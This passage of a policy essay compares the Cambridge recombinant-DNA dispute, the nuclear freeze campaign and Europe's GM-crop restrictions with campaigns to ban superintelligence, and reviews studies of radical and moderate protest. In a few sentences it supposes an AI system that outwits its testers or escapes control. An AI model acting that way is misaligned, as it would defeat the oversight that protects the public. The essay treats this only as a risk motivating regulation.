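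Cambridge is an encouraging example for people who fear that populism will prevent competent regulation. Vellucci's attacks on scientists led within eight months to rules they could follow, mainly because the council gave the decision to a patient panel. But the rules made the technology acceptable and helped it grow, which supporters of a ban on superintelligence would regard as defeat. Biologists could also test the danger in small, sealed experiments, and nobody knows how to do that for a system that might outwit its testers. Vellucci's change of mind is another warning for supporters of a ban, because the AI dividend that Sanders has proposed could win voters over in the same way.

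### The nuclear freeze: a popular demand with experts in front

Many peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, whether or not the Soviet Union did. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that most Americans would support a halt if it also applied to the Soviet Union. Her proposal, published the next April, called for both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It had to be "simple, effective and bilateral", she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

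The organisers of the nuclear freeze campaign tried to look respectable. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, they turned down offers of offices on the East Coast and put their headquarters in St. Louis. They mainly opposed the arms race, though many supporters plainly blamed Ronald Reagan, whose officials talked about winning a nuclear war. Reagan used more conspiratorial language than the campaign did. He said that people who wanted to weaken America were "manipulating honest people", and that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

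In November 1980, voters in western Massachusetts backed a nuclear weapons freeze in 59 of the 62 towns that considered it. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities Reagan won that day, so many people must have voted for both a freeze and a president who promised more weapons. In June 1982, nearly a million people marched in New York. That November, the freeze won in eight of the nine states that voted on it, having already won in Wisconsin. Polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed. Those figures are as favorable as most recent ones for restricting superintelligence.

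Some arms-control experts led the campaign. Roger Molander, who had worked on nuclear policy for three presidents, organised a week of public education in 650 communities. The physicists Feiveson and von Hippel (1983), in *The Nuclear Freeze*, called for an end to the deployment of weapons that could destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike. Other specialists thought a freeze too blunt, because it would stop the replacement of vulnerable weapons with safer ones as well as the building of more dangerous ones. They also expected inspectors to struggle to see what factories were making. *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, published in *Scientific American*, replied that a complete halt would be easier to verify than a partial one. Under a complete halt, any new missile an inspector finds is a violation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the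 freeze a "false answer" to a real problem.

The freeze campaign won a partial victory in December 1982, when the House voted 245 to 176 to remove $988 million for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 751*, 1982). Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the movement with stimulating the revolt, but noted that Congress had held up the money without cancelling the missile.

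In May 1983, after 42 hours of debate, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, considered it purely symbolic. It did not bind the president, and opponents had added a clause ending any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Both sides claimed victory. Reagan called the final text "greatly improved" but still rejected it (Reagan Library, 1983). Later that month the House approved money for the MX missile. The Senate voted down a freeze, and in 1984 Reagan won 49 states.

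Historians disagree about whether the campaign influenced Reagan anyway. Wittner thinks it did. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Paul Lettow and other biographers instead credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. A historian and a retired arms-control negotiator who heard Wittner speak at the Wilson Center accepted most of his argument.

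The White House memos that Maar found are good evidence that officials took the movement seriously. One aide advised against mocking people who supported a freeze on moral grounds. Another argued for adopting the word "freeze" to win over some of the movement. But the memos are mostly about what officials should say. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles was not signed until 1987, and it depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who was in regular contact with Western peace campaigners. European protest also mattered. In a passage quoted by History News Network, Reagan recalled that his first secretary of state wanted early talks partly because of anti-nuclear feeling in Europe.

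Maar argues that the movement faded because politicians borrowed its language while weakening its demand, and because Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield took away its momentum. The plan offered worried voters a technical solution that didn't require trusting Moscow. A president could answer a call to ban superintelligence in the same way, by promising a national programme to make it safe.

Of the three cases, the freeze is the closest to a ban on superintelligence because it needed a rival's consent. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) reports that the Soviet leadership welcomed the idea, and credits the campaign's success to a goal anyone could understand, that both sides should stop where they were. But the freeze would have left both countries with thousands of warheads, so a little cheating would not have given either a decisive advantage. One hidden superintelligence project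 might give its builder that advantage if the technology is as powerful as campaigners fear. The two governments also controlled their own weapons, whereas most advanced AI is built by private companies with customers and shareholders.

### GM crops: a restriction that outlasted the scientific argument

American GM soybeans began arriving in European ports in late 1996. A few months earlier, the British government had admitted that people were probably catching a fatal brain disease from beef that ministers had called safe. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and small farmers' groups wanted governments to keep GM crops out of fields and shops, or at least to require labels.

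Opponents of genetically modified (GM) food blamed Monsanto and other large companies, many of them American, and the regulators who had approved the products. British newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein foods". In 1999 the French farmer José Bové became famous for helping to dismantle a half-built McDonald's, and he also took part in destroying GM rice at a public research centre. His populism was partly nationalist and partly a defence of small producers, so it appealed to people on the left and the right.

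Some scientists shared the campaigners' doubts at first, especially about the effects on wildlife, but major scientific bodies came to disagree with the campaigners about safety. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of research by more than 500 groups and concluded that GM organisms were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about approved GM foods in 2016.

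By then the restrictions were well established. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until Europe had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The European Union approved no new GM crop from late 1998 until May 2004, although it never passed a ban. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. The ruling changed little on farms. A 2015 law let member states refuse cultivation without showing that a crop was unsafe, and 17 countries used it for their whole territory. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize found mostly in Spain. In December 2025, almost three decades after the first shipments, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules.

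In *Targeting Capital* (2009), the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro attribute much of the success of the campaign against GM food to supermarkets. A few large chains competed for shoppers' trust, so when one removed GM ingredients, the others had reason to follow. Shoppers gave up very little, because the new crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies. Governments also had an easy task, because they only had to withhold approval. A licensing system would give opponents of advanced AI models the same advantage.

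Restrictions on GM crops are the best evidence that such rules can survive without scientists' support. Customs officers and food inspectors could enforce them with routine laboratory tests, but inspectors of AI data centres would need rarer skills. Campaigners against superintelligence have more scientific support than opponents of GM crops ever had. But more than a billion people already use AI, and a ban that removed products they like would meet resistance that European supermarkets never faced.

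### Other countries and the time available

The European restriction on GM crops could work without the rest of the world joining. Europeans could still buy GM-free bread even though farmers elsewhere planted about 190 million hectares of GM crops in 2019 and Europe kept importing GM soya for animal feed. A superintelligence that escaped control in Texas or Shenzhen would endanger Europeans too, so a regional ban could last for decades and still fail to protect them.

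The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European attitudes helped to keep GM crops out of much of Africa. A large market could similarly influence AI development abroad by refusing products from companies that ignored a ban. That might change what companies sell, but it would have less effect on a military project with no customers.

| | Cambridge | Nuclear freeze | GM crops in Europe |
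|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to the first government action** | Two weeks from the first hearing | Three years from the proposal to the House vote | About two and a half years from the first soya shipments to the block on approvals |
| **Time to a lasting rule** | Under eight months | More than seven years, and the treaty was not the freeze campaigners had asked for | About seven years, for EU labelling rules |
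| **How to avoid the rule** | Work in another city or country | Build weapons in secret | Grow the crops elsewhere |
| **What inspectors could check** | A few known laboratories | Missiles and the sites that held them | Seeds, fields and food |

Cambridge acted quickly because its council already had power over public health and construction, and because Harvard and MIT went along with the halt. The slower cases needed agreement among governments. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company could catch up within about six months of an American pause. If that is right, a seven-year negotiation would be too slow. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the head of PauseAI's British branch takes hope from the abolitionists, but it also notes that two decades passed between the founding of their committee in 1787 and Britain's ban on the slave trade.

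Superintelligence campaigners might shorten the process by getting officials to use powers they already have, such as export controls and building permits. Those powers would more easily delay superintelligence than lead to a treaty.

### Do radicals help moderates?

Freeze organisers kept their campaign respectable, while Vellucci sought as much publicity as he could. Research on the radical flank effect, which is how extreme groups help or harm moderate ones, offers some guidance on which approach is wiser. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in the 1980s that donations to moderate American civil rights groups grew as more militant groups became prominent. This suggests that donors turned to the moderates as a safer choice, though other events of the 1960s could also have influenced them.

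In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. In each experiment, the description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the other group's aims and tactics varied. When the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

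Some advocates of milder rules hope that a demand for a permanent ban on superintelligence will make audits look reasonable. The study's last result gives that hope little support if the ban's supporters campaign politely. The study did not test whether calling executives oligarchs is radical enough to have that effect.

A study of real protests supports the same conclusion. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, London's orbital motorway. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support for Friends of the Earth. The rise was small,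 and the study had no comparison group unaffected by the protests. A United Nations climate summit was also under way that week and may have contributed.

Radical tactics can still damage the cause itself. For *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on protests that blocked roads, vandalised property or otherwise harmed or disrupted other people. Participants supported a movement less when its protesters did this, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its central aim less. These findings are compatible with the others, because the group that blocks the road loses support, while another group may gain some if people see the two as separate.

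Violence can lose a movement votes as well as approval. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests shifted towards the Democrats by roughly 2 percentage points. Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the presidential election. He separated the effect of violence from other differences between places by using rainfall, which keeps protesters at home for reasons unrelated to politics. The April 2026 attacks were few and mostly the work of individuals, so they are unlikely to have had an effect on that scale, but a series of such attacks might.

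Groups in the AI movement already use different tactics. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, while other activists have held hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat an activist had allegedly made. Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab, who worked on the Just Stop Oil study, told Transformer that radicals can draw attention to a whole subject or leave an entire movement "tarnished". She pointed to Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but gave more moderate groups a chance to win policy changes on home insulation.

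Leicht's doubt that the public could tell radical and moderate AI groups apart therefore matters. The experiments described both groups to participants, and Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for about 50 years. No AI safety group is nearly as familiar. The studies also measured only the general public's opinions, and a civil servant or engineer deciding whether to work with a campaign may be less forgiving.

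The Cambridge councillors could easily tell Vellucci's ban from the review board's rules, and they could vote against the ban and for the rules on the same night. His ban may have made the rules look moderate. Congress could face a similar choice between the full ban on superintelligence and Casar's narrower bill on recursive self-improvement. But Casar backs both, so opponents can present the narrower bill as the first step towards the ban.
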